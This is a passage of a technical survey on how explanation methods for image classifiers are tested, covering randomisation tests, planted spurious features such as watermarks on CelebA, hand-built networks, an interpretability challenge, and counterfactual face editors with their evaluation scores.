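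Efficient MPRT cannot detect when importance values only change position, because a histogram does not record where the values are. If randomisation moved all the importance from the bar of a 7 to an empty corner without altering the values, the score would be 0, the same as for an unchanged map. The two revised tests were usually more consistent than the original when Hedström and colleagues slightly disturbed the pictures and networks, but consistency does not show which ranking is correct.

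### How researchers used the test in 2026

The original top-down test remains in use. *FedXCrop* (2026), on detecting crop diseases, applied it to 40 pictures of apple leaves and reports these rank correlations with the original maps:

| Randomised so far | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Last feature block as well | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Next group of blocks as well | 0.29 | 0.32 |
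| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

*FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails because much of its map reflects simple image structure rather than what the network learned. Based on the argument by Binder and colleagues, the high similarity values may have another explanation. They occur only while most of the trained layers are intact, when a faithful map may well stay similar too. Once the whole network is random, the two methods have nearly the same similarity values.

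*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the criticism and treats the test as one diagnostic among several. It randomised the last three fully connected layers of the VGG16 network. One version of its own method, SplitLRP, then gave maps with a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. The intact lower layers probably do not fully explain this similarity, since the maps from another version of the method changed more.

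The choice of similarity measure can still reverse the conclusion. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which tests explanations of medical images, one kind of map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original after full randomisation. But the top tenth of its regions overlapped with the original top tenth by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two maps whose values are all positive and nearly equal. For example, if the values average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, two unrelated maps have a cosine similarity of about 0.96.

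### A necessary condition with a missing premise

Sarpong and Commey describe both randomisation tests as necessary but not sufficient for an attribution method to count as an explanation. Passing them is not always necessary, though, because a faithful method has to return different maps for two networks only if the networks rely on different things in the picture, and different weights do not guarantee this. A failure therefore counts against a method only to the extent that the tester has other evidence that the networks differ in what they rely on, which is usually missing on ordinary MNIST.

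An untrained network can also have nothing to explain. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports that the output of a fully randomised ResNet-50 did not depend on the parts of the picture that LIME and KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP) switch on and off. Both methods therefore returned a constant map, which is correct for that network. The paper assigns constant maps a similarity of 0 by convention, so both methods pass the test.

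Passing the randomisation test is weak evidence that a method is faithful, because a method can depend on the weights without describing what they do. A program could use the weights to seed a random number generator and output the noise as a map. Any change to the weights would produce an unrelated map, so the program would pass at every stage. A method that turned faithful maps upside down would also pass, since its maps would change exactly as much as the correct ones. Plain gradients passed in 2018 but did no better than a random ranking under ROAR. The ROAR result has its own problems, but passing the randomisation test is no reason to dismiss it.

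The test detects methods that draw their maps from the picture alone, such as edge detectors, unless noise hides them. To catch an upside-down map, the tester has to know where the importance should be. Yona and Greenfeld make this possible by adding shapes to the images. When they switch from the network that identifies digits to the one that identifies shapes, a faithful map has to move from the digit to the rectangle or circle.

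## Training a classifier on a rule the tester knows

A tester who controls how the training pictures relate to their labels can work out in advance what a good explanation should contain. For example, the tester could add a grey square to every picture of a 7 and to no other digit, train a network on these pictures, and check whether its attribution maps highlight the square. The link between the square and the label is a planted rule, and Yona and Greenfeld's half-digit and added-shape tasks also used planted rules.

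The tester controls the labels, but training determines what the network learns from them. A network can recognise these 7s by the square, by their strokes or by both. If a map highlights only the strokes, the map may be wrong, or the network may have ignored the square. A planted rule provides ground truth about the model only if the tester can show that the network follows it. Some testers just add a feature that correlates with the label, some design data on which only one feature can give high accuracy, and some set the network's weights by hand.

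### Features that go with the label

Decoy-MNIST adds a small grey square to a random corner of each MNIST picture. The square's shade depends on the digit in the training pictures but is random in the test pictures, so a network that relies on the shade does badly on the test.

In Coloured MNIST, the extra feature is the colour of the digit itself. In the version used in *ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024), the network has to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. In 99 per cent of cases the low digits are blue and the high ones red, so a network that used only the colour would be right 99 per cent of the time.

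CelebA contains such correlations without anyone planting them. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 pictures in its standard training set show blond men, so gender is a spurious feature for a classifier of blond hair. The classifier could not use gender instead of hair colour, because most of the women are not blond, but it could use both. If it labelled only blond women as blond, it would be right on 99.1 per cent of the training pictures.

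A drawback of Coloured MNIST for testing attribution maps is that a digit's colour and shape occupy the same pixels. A map that highlights the ink is therefore correct whether the network uses colour or shape. Decoy-MNIST puts the decoy and the digit in different places, so a map can show which one the network uses. Coloured MNIST is better suited to testing concept explanations and counterfactuals, which can name or change the colour separately from the shape.

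### Checking pictures on which the features conflict

A tester can find out whether a network follows a digit's shape or its colour by showing it pictures in which the two indicate different classes. Suppose there are two classes, shape defines the correct label, and colour agrees with shape in 98 per cent of the training pictures. Three networks each classify 99 per cent of the agreeing pictures correctly. The last column of the table gives their accuracy on new pictures with the same 98 per cent agreement.

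| Network | Correct where colour and shape agree | Follows colour where they conflict | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 95% | 97.1% |
| B | 99% | 5% | 98.9% |
| C | 99% | 50% | 98.0% |

Networks A and B differ by less than two percentage points in overall accuracy, although A relies mainly on colour and B mainly on shape. The tester has a simple rule for each network that an explanation method should recover.

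Network C has no such rule. It may use colour for some digits and shape for others, weigh one against the other in every picture, or respond almost at random when the two conflict. Explaining C's predictions by colour is therefore no more correct than explaining them by shape. The tester can still recolour a single digit and see whether the predicted class changes, but cannot score a method on the assumption that all of C's predictions have the same explanation.

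The conflicting pictures have to be new, because a network can memorise the few in its training set. There also have to be enough of them to distinguish C from a network with a clear preference. A measured share of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points with 200 conflicting pictures, but about 31 points with ten, which is too wide.

### A watermark and the gender of blond people

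For CelebA, the pictures of blond men provide this check. A classifier that used only hair colour should recognise blond men about as well as blond women, and one that followed the rule "blond hair and a woman" should recognise no blond men. Chakraborty and colleagues list an ordinarily trained network that classified 95.9 per cent of all pictures correctly, but only 41.1 per cent in the worst of the four groups formed by hair and gender. That group is almost certainly the blond men. This network resembles C more than A or B. It may, for instance, require lighter hair to classify a man as blond than it does for a woman.

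A network trained to reduce the error in its worst group reached 88.9 per cent accuracy in that group and 92.9 per cent overall, so blond men are not especially hard to classify. The network that fails on most of them has higher overall accuracy, and a tester who looked only at that figure would prefer it.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared a natural spurious feature, gender, with a planted one, a watermark. For a classifier of smiles, they added the watermark to the lower right corner of each face and made it bolder in most of the smiling pictures. For a classifier of blond hair, they selected pictures so that gender matched the label as often as the watermark's boldness did for smiles. In the version described here, that was 98 per cent of the pictures. They used 800 pictures for training and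 200 for validation, which means choosing the best version of a network during training.

| | Smiling, with watermark | Blond hair, with gender |
|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy, same correlation as in training | 94.0% | 92.0% |
| Test accuracy, average of the four groups | 51.3% | 72.7% |
| Test accuracy, worst group | 7.3% | 38.2% |

A network that used only the spurious feature would average 50 per cent accuracy over the four groups and score 0 in the worst. Unlike the blond-hair network, the watermark network comes close to these scores, so its planted rule is a reasonable ground truth for testing explanations.

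Delzer and Bender attribute the difference mainly to simplicity, since networks tend to learn simple features first and a watermark is simpler than gender. But their comparison also changes the task, and blond hair is easier to detect than a smile, so the network is less likely to rely on a shortcut. Adding the watermark to the blond-hair task would separate the two explanations.

Their results also show why new pictures are needed. The blond-hair network classified every training picture correctly, including the 16 in which hair and gender conflicted. In the smallest group in the test set, apparently the blond men, it classified about 63 of 165 correctly. The validation set contained only two pictures from each conflicting group, so accuracy on each of those groups could only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent.

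### Data on which only the digit can give high accuracy

The tester can avoid much of this uncertainty by using a dataset in which only one feature predicts the class. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) does this with BlockMNIST. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. The signal block shows an MNIST digit, which determines the class. The null block always shows the same square with two diagonals, so it carries no information about the class. A network can only be accurate by using the digit, wherever it appears.

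Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by the size of the gradient, ignoring its sign. For two ordinary networks, a ResNet-18 and a small fully connected network, the gradients highlighted both blocks. Shah and colleagues repeated the test with adversarially trained networks, which learn from copies of the training pictures altered to fool them. The gradients of these robust networks highlighted only the digit.

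Shah and colleagues call the first result feature leakage. The gradient for a picture with the digit at the bottom also highlights the top, because other pictures in the data have their digit there. They prove that this happens in very wide networks with one hidden layer on a simplified version of the data.

#### Feature leakage with four pixels

Four pixels are enough to reproduce leakage. Let each block have two pixels. The digit is (1, 0) in class 1 and (0, 1) in class 0, and the null block is always (1, 1). A network computes

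score = (top₁ − top₂) + (bottom₁ − bottom₂)

and chooses class 1 if the score is positive. The null block contributes 1 − 1 = 0, so the score is 1 for every picture of class 1 and −1 for every picture of class 0, and the network is always right.

The gradient is (1, −1, 1, −1) for every picture. Judged by its absolute values, all four pixels are equally important, wherever the digit is. But setting the whole null block to 0 leaves the score unchanged, while setting the digit to 0 brings the score to 0.

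The gradient is accurate for this network. Setting only the first pixel of the null block to 0 lowers the score by 1, as the gradient predicts. The two effects within the null block cancel, but their sizes alone do not show this. The mistake is therefore to treat the size of the gradient as the importance of a region.

Adversarial training reduces a network's response to small changes, probably including changes to the null block. The cleaner gradients of robust networks may therefore be correct descriptions of networks that respond less to the null block, rather than evidence that the gradient method works better on robust networks.

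High accuracy on BlockMNIST proves that a network uses the digit, but not that it ignores the null block. The network could use that block to find which half of the image contains the digit. The tester could check this by replacing the null block with a blank one and counting how many predictions change.

Shah and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on ordinary pictures using a variant of ROAR. They trained one new network on only the top-ranked pixels and another on only the bottom-ranked ones, then subtracted the second network's accuracy from the first's. The difference should be positive if large gradients mark useful pixels. It was consistently positive for robust networks but not for ordinary ones. Because this test trains new networks, it shares ROAR's weakness of measuring what is informative in the data. Shah and colleagues designed BlockMNIST to supply the missing ground truth.

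### Setting the weights by hand

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) argue that designing the data does not ensure that a network learns the intended rule. In their demonstration, objects at the centre and at the edge of each picture were both meant to determine the label. A trained network classified all the training pictures correctly but used only the objects at the edge. Scoring attribution maps against the design would have penalised a map that correctly left out the centre.

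AttributionLab sets every weight in its networks by hand. Its main network names the most common colour in a picture that contains several coloured patches on a fixed background. The network detects the pixels of each listed colour, counts them and uses the count as the score for that colour's class.

The detector is built from ReLU, a standard function in neural networks that replaces negative numbers with 0. For whole numbers, the expression

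above(x, i) = ReLU( ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1) )

is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. Subtracting two such steps picks out a single number:

equals(x, N) = ReLU( above(x, N − 1) − above(x, N) )

For N = 127, an input of 127 gives 1 − 0 = 1, an input of 126 gives 0 − 0 = 0 and an input of 128 gives 1 − 1 = 0. A pixel has three values, for red, green and blue. To detect the orange (255, 127, 0), the network computes

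ReLU( equals(red, 255) + equals(green, 127) + equals(blue, 0) − 2 )

which is 1 only if all three values match. Convolutional layers then add up the matches over the picture. One version has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, about half as many parameters as a small standard network, ResNet-8.

Every patch pixel affects the output, and pixels of the same colour affect it equally. Pixels of the winning colour support the prediction, while pixels of the other listed colours count against it because of the softmax. This answer key holds only for replacing patch pixels with background or the reverse. Painting a background pixel orange would also change the count, even though the key assigns the background no importance.

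#### What the attribution methods returned

Even on this fully known network, common attribution methods gave clearly different maps of the same picture. Zhang and colleagues describe how DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, failed. It highlighted the right pixels but gave some positive values and others negative values, even when they were close together and similar in colour.

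DeepSHAP can pass or fail depending on whether the score takes signs into account. Suppose a map gives half the pixels of the winning colour a value of +1, the other half −1 and everything else 0. If the score ignores signs, the map is perfect, because it marks all the pixels of that colour and no others. If the score counts only positive values as support for the prediction, the map marks only half of the supporting pixels correctly, and all its negative values wrongly fall on the other half. A heatmap coloured by absolute value would not show this error.

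AttributionLab can also imitate distribution shift. Extra channels stay at 0 for the listed colours and the background but switch on for any other colour, and random connections feed them into the count. A tester who removes a patch pixel by painting it the background colour lowers the count by one, as intended, but using any other unlisted colour switches on the extra channels and changes the scores unpredictably. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the usual removal tests are unreliable under these conditions. The tester knows that the replacement colour caused the error, which would not be the case with a trained network.

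They treat the laboratory as a way to reject methods, not to certify them. If a method is claimed to work on all networks of a certain type, failing on one of them refutes that claim. But the colour detector is unusual for its type. Changing a pixel's green value from 127 to 128, which no person would notice, switches the detector off, and trained networks seldom respond so abruptly to a single pixel. A method that fails on the detector might do better on smoother networks, so the failure refutes the general claim but is weaker evidence that the method would fail on a trained face classifier.

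### Recovering a secret labelling rule

In the tests above, the people who score the explanations know the rule. In February 2023, Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, set a public challenge in which contestants had to recover a secret rule. He used the rule to label each MNIST picture 0 or 1, then trained a small convolutional network that labelled about 95.6 per cent of the test pictures correctly. Contestants received the network, the pictures and some hints. Casper writes in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that he wanted to prevent contestants from choosing a task because it was easy. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a network's algorithm from its weights and internal values.

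Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved it. They plotted the values of the 200 units in the last hidden layer along the two directions in which those values varied most. The pictures formed a V, with those labelled 0 near the corner and those labelled 1 along the two arms. To see what the units responded to, they generated pictures that strongly activated each one. Many resembled a handwritten 1 or its negative, a dark 1 on a light background.

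One of the hints was a picture of a 1, which lay at the far end of one arm, and its negative lay along the other. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn proposed that the network labels a picture 1 if it is very similar or very dissimilar to the hint picture, and 0 otherwise. To measure similarity, they subtracted 0.5 from each pixel of the hint picture, multiplied the result by the corresponding pixel of the picture being labelled, and added up the products. This rule reproduced 96.2 per cent of the network's labels.

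Casper's own rule used the L1 distance, the sum of the differences between corresponding pixels without their signs. He labelled pictures 1 if they were close to the hint picture or far from it, and 0 at medium distances. The two rules look different but are nearly the same. If every pixel cᵢ of the hint picture is either 0 or 1, and the pixels xᵢ of the other picture lie between 0 and 1, then

Σ |xᵢ − cᵢ| = Σ cᵢ − 2 Σ xᵢ (cᵢ − 0.5)

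The first sum on the right is constant, so a medium distance is equivalent to a medium similarity. The real hint picture has some grey pixels, so this equivalence is approximate.

#### Evidence from inside the network

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn tested their explanation by changing the network's internal values, because another rule might match the network's labels nearly as well. They had identified 48 units that detect the 1, 31 that detect its negative and 121 that do nothing. When they switched off the 31 units, the network's labels for pictures resembling the negative fell to chance level, while switching off the 48 had little effect on those pictures. The result was the reverse for pictures resembling the 1.

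Their first attempt failed because they used a baseline of 0, which was not the resting value of the units that detect the negative. Nearly every picture moved to class 1. Using each unit's lowest value on the data as the baseline solved the problem.

They also applied causal scrubbing, which replaces a unit's value with its value on another picture that should be equivalent under the proposed explanation. For a picture unlike the 1, for example, they gave the 1-detecting units values taken from other pictures unlike the 1. If the explanation is correct, these swaps should not change the labels. When they swapped all the units at once, 93 to 94 per cent of the labels stayed the same, compared with about half expected by chance.

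Because of the hint, the result is weaker evidence that the rule can be found without help. Casper regrets giving the hint because one person used it to find the rule by trying inputs, without analysing the network's internals. He is confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without it. The internal tests still support the pair's idea as a description of the network, because those tests do not depend on how the pair arrived at it.

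### A network that had not learned its labelling function

In the second part of the challenge, the labelling function was not recoverable. A small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, took two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and returned 0 or 1. Casper's labelling function combined square roots, powers, a remainder and several thresholds. After training on half of the 12,769 pairs, the network labelled 98.6 per cent of all the pairs correctly.

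Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that the network had largely memorised which regions of the 113 by 113 grid belong to each class. Its output depended mostly on two internal quantities, each the sum of one stored value for the first number and one for the second, and it returned 1 if both were above a threshold. When they applied causal scrubbing to this description, about 94 per cent of the labels were still correct. They argued that nobody could feasibly work out Casper's function from the network, because the network did not compute it.

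Casper accepted this as a solution, with reservations. He concluded that the network had filled in missing pairs from their neighbours instead of finding an underlying formula, and he took this as evidence against the hope that networks generally contain neat programs.

Scoring the explanations against the labelling function would have rejected the correct description of the transformer and accepted a program based on a correct guess of Casper's formula. Checking inputs where the labelling function and the memorised regions disagree would have only partly revealed the problem, because there are few such pairs, mostly near curved boundaries.

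### Looking for a spurious feature that nobody has named

Contestants in Casper's challenge knew there was a rule to find, but someone checking a medical classifier may not know whether it has learned a spurious feature. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help in this situation.

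They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in images of a single class. For example, they put a hospital's tag on all the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

They then checked that the network had learned the signal. To compute their spurious score, they took the pictures that the network had put in another class, added the tag, and measured the share that switched to the tagged class. They called a network spurious if the score was above 0.85 and normal if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class. This is a form of the conflict check, and it leaves out networks like C.

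Three measures compare the explanations of the two kinds of network.

- **Known-signal detection** compares the spurious network's explanation of a tagged picture with the correct answer, a map that highlights only the tag. High similarity is good.
- **Cause for concern** compares the explanations of the spurious and normal networks on pictures without the tag. If they are very similar, a user who has only such pictures gets no warning.
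- **False alarm** compares the two networks' explanations of tagged pictures. High similarity means that the method may suggest that the normal network relies on the tag too.

The measures for attribution maps use SSIM, the structural similarity score from the randomisation tests. Adebayo and colleagues tested attribution methods including gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. They also tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept chosen by the user, and influence functions, which rank the training images by their effect on a prediction.

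When the tester knew what to look for, attribution maps and TCAV could detect the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. Attribution maps also produced false alarms. No method reliably revealed a signal the tester didn't know about.

As in the randomisation tests, similar maps can be correct for both networks. If the tag is absent, a spurious network may well use the bones in the same way as a normal one. The cause-for-concern measure shows whether a method would warn the user, not whether its map is correct.

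#### The study with 200 people

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge classifiers of dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers told one of two randomly assigned groups about possible spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV results, influential training pictures or, as a control, only the predictions. They rated on a five-point scale whether they would recommend the classifier for use, and gave their reasons.

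The explanations helped people detect the spurious networks only if the people had been warned, the method was TCAV, and the signal was visible. TCAV requires someone to name the concept in advance, which gives the user much of the answer.

### Measuring information that people may not see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that the three measures are hard to interpret. They created artificial heatmaps for a simple shape-recognition task with a planted stripe. The ideal heatmaps always highlighted the correct feature, and the random ones were noise.

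| Heatmaps | EDS | Known-signal detection | Cause for concern | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.823 | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| Ideal with added noise | 0.702 | 0.970 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Random | 0.512 | 0.965 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

In the last three columns, a perfect method scores almost the same as noise. This may be partly due to the scale of the heatmaps. If the values in both maps vary little compared with the constant in SSIM's formula, the score is close to 1 even for unrelated maps. The table is a good reason to check random maps when using SSIM, but it does not show that the original results were meaningless, since Adebayo and colleagues found similarities far below 0.1 between random images.

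To calculate an Explainer Divergence Score, the tester trains 100 networks with the spurious feature and 100 without it. A separate classifier then learns to identify the kind of network from a single explanation. It trains on explanations from 70 networks of each kind, and the score is its accuracy on explanations from the other 30 of each kind. Random guessing gives 0.5. The score means the same for heatmaps, influential examples and concepts, so the tester can compare them directly.

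On dSprites, a collection of simple artificial shapes, heatmaps scored 0.80 for a planted square, 0.83 for a stripe and 0.72 for noise over the whole picture. Influential examples scored 0.89, 0.88 and 0.80. Heatmaps were informative even for pictures without the planted feature, scoring 0.84 to 0.90, provided that the shape belonged to the class associated with that feature. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations often contain a lot of information about spurious features that people cannot see.

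Their results are compatible with the user study, because a program can detect a pattern that a person misses. But "unknown" has a different meaning here, because half of the 140 networks the classifier learned from had exactly the feature it was later tested on, whereas the participants without a warning had no examples of it. It would be fairer to train the classifier on squares and stripes and test it on a feature absent from its training data.

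A high score is not evidence of faithfulness either. Like the randomisation test, EDS would not detect a method that turned every heatmap upside down, because the classifier could learn the inverted patterns just as well. The classifier could also tell the two groups of networks apart by an incidental difference, such as how noisy their gradients are. As with encoding, an explanation can contain the answer in a form that a reader would not understand correctly.

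### From planted rules to natural ones

Planted features are usually small, easy to see and confined to one place, unlike many natural features. In a CelebA photograph, for example, the signs of gender include beards, make-up, hairstyle and the shape of the face, so there is no single region that an attribution map should highlight.

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy, which computes a heatmap for every picture and groups similar heatmaps, in the hope that each group corresponds to one way of reaching the decision. On artificial pictures with a planted background brightness, it separated the groups almost perfectly. It did much worse with the watermark, where only six of the 30 unsmiling faces it placed in the bold-watermark group belonged there. With gender, Delzer and Bender obtained no usable groups, although they knew what they were looking for and tried many settings.

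The data caused some of the difficulty, since each conflicting group had only ten pictures. The failure on gender is also ambiguous. SpRAy often grouped the faces by background colour, which seems to have correlated with hair colour by chance in the 1,000 selected pictures. If the network relied on the background, these groups were correct and the tester's expectation was wrong. Delzer and Bender could not check this because CelebA has no labels for background colour.

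If a method finds a planted rule, that is good evidence that it can find others of the same kind, such as a logo in a corner. It is weak evidence that the method can find features that are spread over a face or leave no visible mark, as the results for blurred backgrounds also suggest. Failure to find a simple rule is stronger evidence against the method, provided the conflict check has confirmed that the network follows the rule, because natural rules are seldom easier to find.

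The conflict check is harder to interpret when the feature is natural. A tester can add a watermark without changing anything else in the picture, but blond men differ from blond women in many ways. If a classifier misses most of the blond men, it may be responding to short hair, a beard or the absence of lipstick. To separate these possibilities, the tester has to change one feature of a face and keep the rest the same.

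## Testing counterfactual explanations on CelebA faces

A tester could check whether a classifier of blond hair also relies on make-up by comparing its outputs for the same face with and without make-up. CelebA has no such pairs of photographs, so someone has to create them. Counterfactual explainers create pairs automatically by editing a face until the classifier's output changes.

### How an explainer edits a face

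An explainer that searches for new pixel values directly usually ends up with faint noise, like the changes that made a classifier label a 9 as "seven". Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022) write in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* that the changes in a counterfactual explanation have to be understandable, while the noise in an adversarial picture is invisible to people. Most explainers for faces therefore edit the picture through a generative model, a network trained on many photographs to produce realistic new ones.

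*Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari, 2023) uses Latent Shift, one of the simplest methods. Latent Shift needs an encoder, which compresses a face into a list of numbers called a latent code, and a decoder D, which turns the code back into a picture.

1. Encode the face as a code z.
2. Decode z, run the classifier f on the result, and calculate how its output changes with each number in z.
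3. Move the code a distance λ against this gradient: z_λ = z − λ ∂f(D(z))/∂z.
4. Decode z_λ, and increase λ until the classifier's output has fallen by 0.6 or starts to rise.

*Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues, 2021) proposes DiVE, which also works on a latent code, here made up of 128 numbers. DiVE searches for several edits at once and penalises similarity between them, so that one might change the hair and another the mouth.

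DiME, the method of Jeanneret and colleagues, uses a diffusion model, which is trained to remove noise from pictures in small steps. DiME adds moderate noise to the photograph, then removes it over 60 steps. At each step, the classifier's gradient pushes the picture towards the target class, while a second term keeps it similar to the original. The noise never covers the picture completely, so the coarse layout of the face survives. One explanation takes about 1,800 runs of the diffusion model.

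### The generator's share in the edit

An explainer might darken a blond woman's hair and also remove her make-up. The same picture could result because the classifier relies on both features, or because the generator has learned from CelebA that blond hair and make-up go together and so changes both whenever it changes one.

A small calculation shows how complete this confusion can be. Let h be the lightness of the hair and m the amount of make-up, both scaled to variance 1. Suppose the generator computes them as weighted sums of independent latent variables, each with variance 1. A small step along the classifier's gradient then changes (h, m) in proportion to Σg, where g contains the classifier's weights for h and m, and Σ is the correlation matrix of h and m in the generator's faces.

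| Classifier's score | Correlation between h and m in the generator | Change in hair | Change in make-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| h + 0.6m | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |

The first classifier ignores make-up and the second uses it, yet the counterfactual explanation edits the face in the same way for both. A tester could tell the classifiers apart by changing only the make-up, which would change only the second classifier's score. The tester could also run the same generator with a classifier known to ignore make-up. If the make-up still changes, the change comes from the generator.

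The generator can also cause an explanation to miss a feature the classifier does use. Cohen and colleagues warn that bias in the generator can limit which features it can change, so that spurious ones go undetected. In one of their experiments, on photographs of birds, a generator trained on a broad collection of pictures had difficulty changing the birds' features.

An edit made through a generator is easy to describe in terms of hair or make-up, but the description may fit the generator better than the classifier. A direct search over pixels avoids this problem because it uses no generator. The noise it finds reveals a real sensitivity of the classifier but almost nothing about hair or make-up.

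### Starting from the classifier's own features

Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, object to explainers that bring their own encoder, because the resulting edits need not correspond to the classifier's decision boundary. Their method, Mirror-CFE, starts from the internal values z that the classifier's last layer converts into scores. At this point, the boundary between two classes is flat, since it consists of the values for which the two scores are equal. Mirror-CFE treats it as a mirror and moves z straight towards its reflection:

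z(k) = z − 2k d n

Here n is the direction perpendicular to the boundary, d is the signed distance from the boundary, and k runs from 0 to 1. At k = 0.5 the point lies on the boundary, and at k = 1 it is the mirror image of the starting point.

Their illustration turns a 4 into a 9. Suppose the score for "nine" starts 2 points below the score for "four". If we consider only these two classes, the probability of "nine" is 0.12 at the start, 0.50 at k = 0.5, 0.60 at k = 0.6 and 0.88 at k = 1. A viewer can watch the digit change gradually as k increases.

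Mirror-CFE still needs a generator to convert z(k) into pixels. Chowdhury and colleagues train one to produce realistic images to which the classifier assigns the intended probabilities. They report that, on four image datasets, Mirror-CFE changes the classifier's prediction more reliably than earlier methods while keeping the images similar to the originals.

The path through the classifier's internal values is faithful by construction, but the image generated from it may not be. A classifier of hair colour may discard most information about make-up before its last layer. The generator then has to fill in the make-up, and will most likely use whatever usually accompanies the new hair colour. Checking the classifier's probabilities would not reveal this, because make-up would not affect them.

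A generator can also produce invisible noise. When Chowdhury and colleagues used an ordinary penalty for distance from the original picture, their generator learned to return nearly the same picture with imperceptible noise that changed the class. They replaced the penalty with one based on two distances, from the edited picture to the original and from the edited picture to real pictures of the target class. The ratio of these distances has to be about the same in pixels as in the classifier's internal values.

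### Scores for edited faces

Researchers usually compare explainers by a handful of scores, most of which measure the quality of the pictures.

| Score | What it measures | Bearing on faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Share of faces for which the edit changes the classifier's answer | A low rate is a failure, but a high one shows only that the search worked |
| FID (Fréchet inception distance) | Difference between the overall statistics of edited and real pictures | Indirect: a low value suggests less distribution shift |
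| Face verification accuracy | Share of edits that a face-recognition network matches to the original person | Little, and it can penalise a faithful edit |
| Number of attributes changed | Average number of CelebA attributes that an oracle classifier judges to have changed | Depends on how many attributes the classifier uses |
| Correlation difference | Gap between correlations in the labels and correlations in the edits | Compares the edits with the dataset, not with the classifier |

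A faithful edit can score poorly on face verification accuracy when the classifier relies on something that makes a person recognisable. If a smile classifier relies on gender, a faithful counterfactual has to change the gender, and the edited face may no longer match the original.

Scores calculated only on successful edits also depend on the flip rate. Jeanneret and colleagues found that DiVE changed the smile classifier's prediction for only 44.6 per cent of faces. When they let it search for 100 steps, the flip rate rose to 92.0 per cent, but face verification accuracy fell from 97.3 to 73.4 per cent. Part of DiVE's original accuracy came from leaving out the difficult faces. DiME had a flip rate of 97.6 per cent, a verification accuracy of 98.3 per cent and a much lower FID, 3.17 compared with 36.8 for the longer DiVE search.

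Jeanneret and colleagues point out that treating a low number of changed attributes as good, as papers often do, can reward the wrong method. If a classifier relies on several correlated attributes, an explainer that edits only the smile will score better than one that reveals them all.

They propose the correlation difference (CD) instead. For a target attribute q, such as smiling, and every attribute a,

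CD = Σₐ | c(q, a) − c′(q, a) |

Here c is the correlation between the two attributes in CelebA's labels. To calculate c′, the tester uses the oracle to record whether each attribute appeared (1), disappeared (−1) or stayed the same (0) in each edit, then correlates these changes. DiME scored 2.30 and the longer DiVE search 2.36, where lower is better, a difference of about 0.0015 for each of the 40 attributes. DiME had a clearer lead in the number of attributes changed, 3.72 to 4.63, but Jeanneret and colleagues conclude that this lead was misleading.

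The correlation difference assumes that the classifier uses attributes to the extent that they are correlated in the labels. If a smile classifier ignored make-up, a faithful explainer would leave the make-up alone, and the score would penalise the explainer for it. Cohen and colleagues report such a mismatch for "male" and "big nose", which were strongly correlated both in CelebA's labels and in their classifiers' outputs, although an edit aimed at one classifier had little effect on the other. For "pointy nose" and "smiling", the correlation was weak but the edits had a strong effect. The generator may have caused the second result, but it is hard to see how a generator that merely copied the data's correlations could have caused the first.

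### An oracle that makes the same mistakes

Counting changed attributes requires an oracle classifier to judge which attributes an edited face shows. Jeanneret and colleagues built theirs by further training a face-recognition network, originally trained on VGGFace2, on CelebA's labels. They warn that this is safe only if the attributes are largely independent, which they are not in CelebA.

Suppose the oracle's make-up prediction depends partly on hair colour. An explainer changes only the hair, and the oracle's make-up prediction changes too. Because of this shortcut in the oracle, the tester blames the explainer for an unwanted change or concludes that the classifier relies on make-up.

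A shortcut shared by the classifier and the oracle can also hide an error. Rodríguez and colleagues consider an explanation valuable if the two models label the edited face differently, since this suggests that the classifier is wrong. If both label high cheekbones as a smile, their predictions match and the test misses the error. Rodríguez and colleagues expect this to be less likely with an oracle based on VGGFace2, which has about ten times as much data and was collected for a different task.

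They also compared the oracle with 20 people, who judged whether the edited faces still showed the attribute. The people's answers correlated with the oracle's at 0.17 to 0.37, depending on the explainer. These correlations are statistically significant but low for an oracle that stands in for human judgement. One reason is that half of the original photographs were borderline cases for the oracle.

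The choice of judge also affected how different the explainers looked. People judged that 41.9 per cent of the edits by DiVE's best version fooled the classifier without changing the attribute, compared with 38.4 per cent for xGEM+, an older method rebuilt with DiVE's network design. In a separate test on the attribute "young", judged by the oracle, the figures were 51.1 per cent for DiVE and 18.6 per cent for xGEM+. The two tests are not directly comparable because they used different attributes, but DiVE had a large lead only in the oracle's test.

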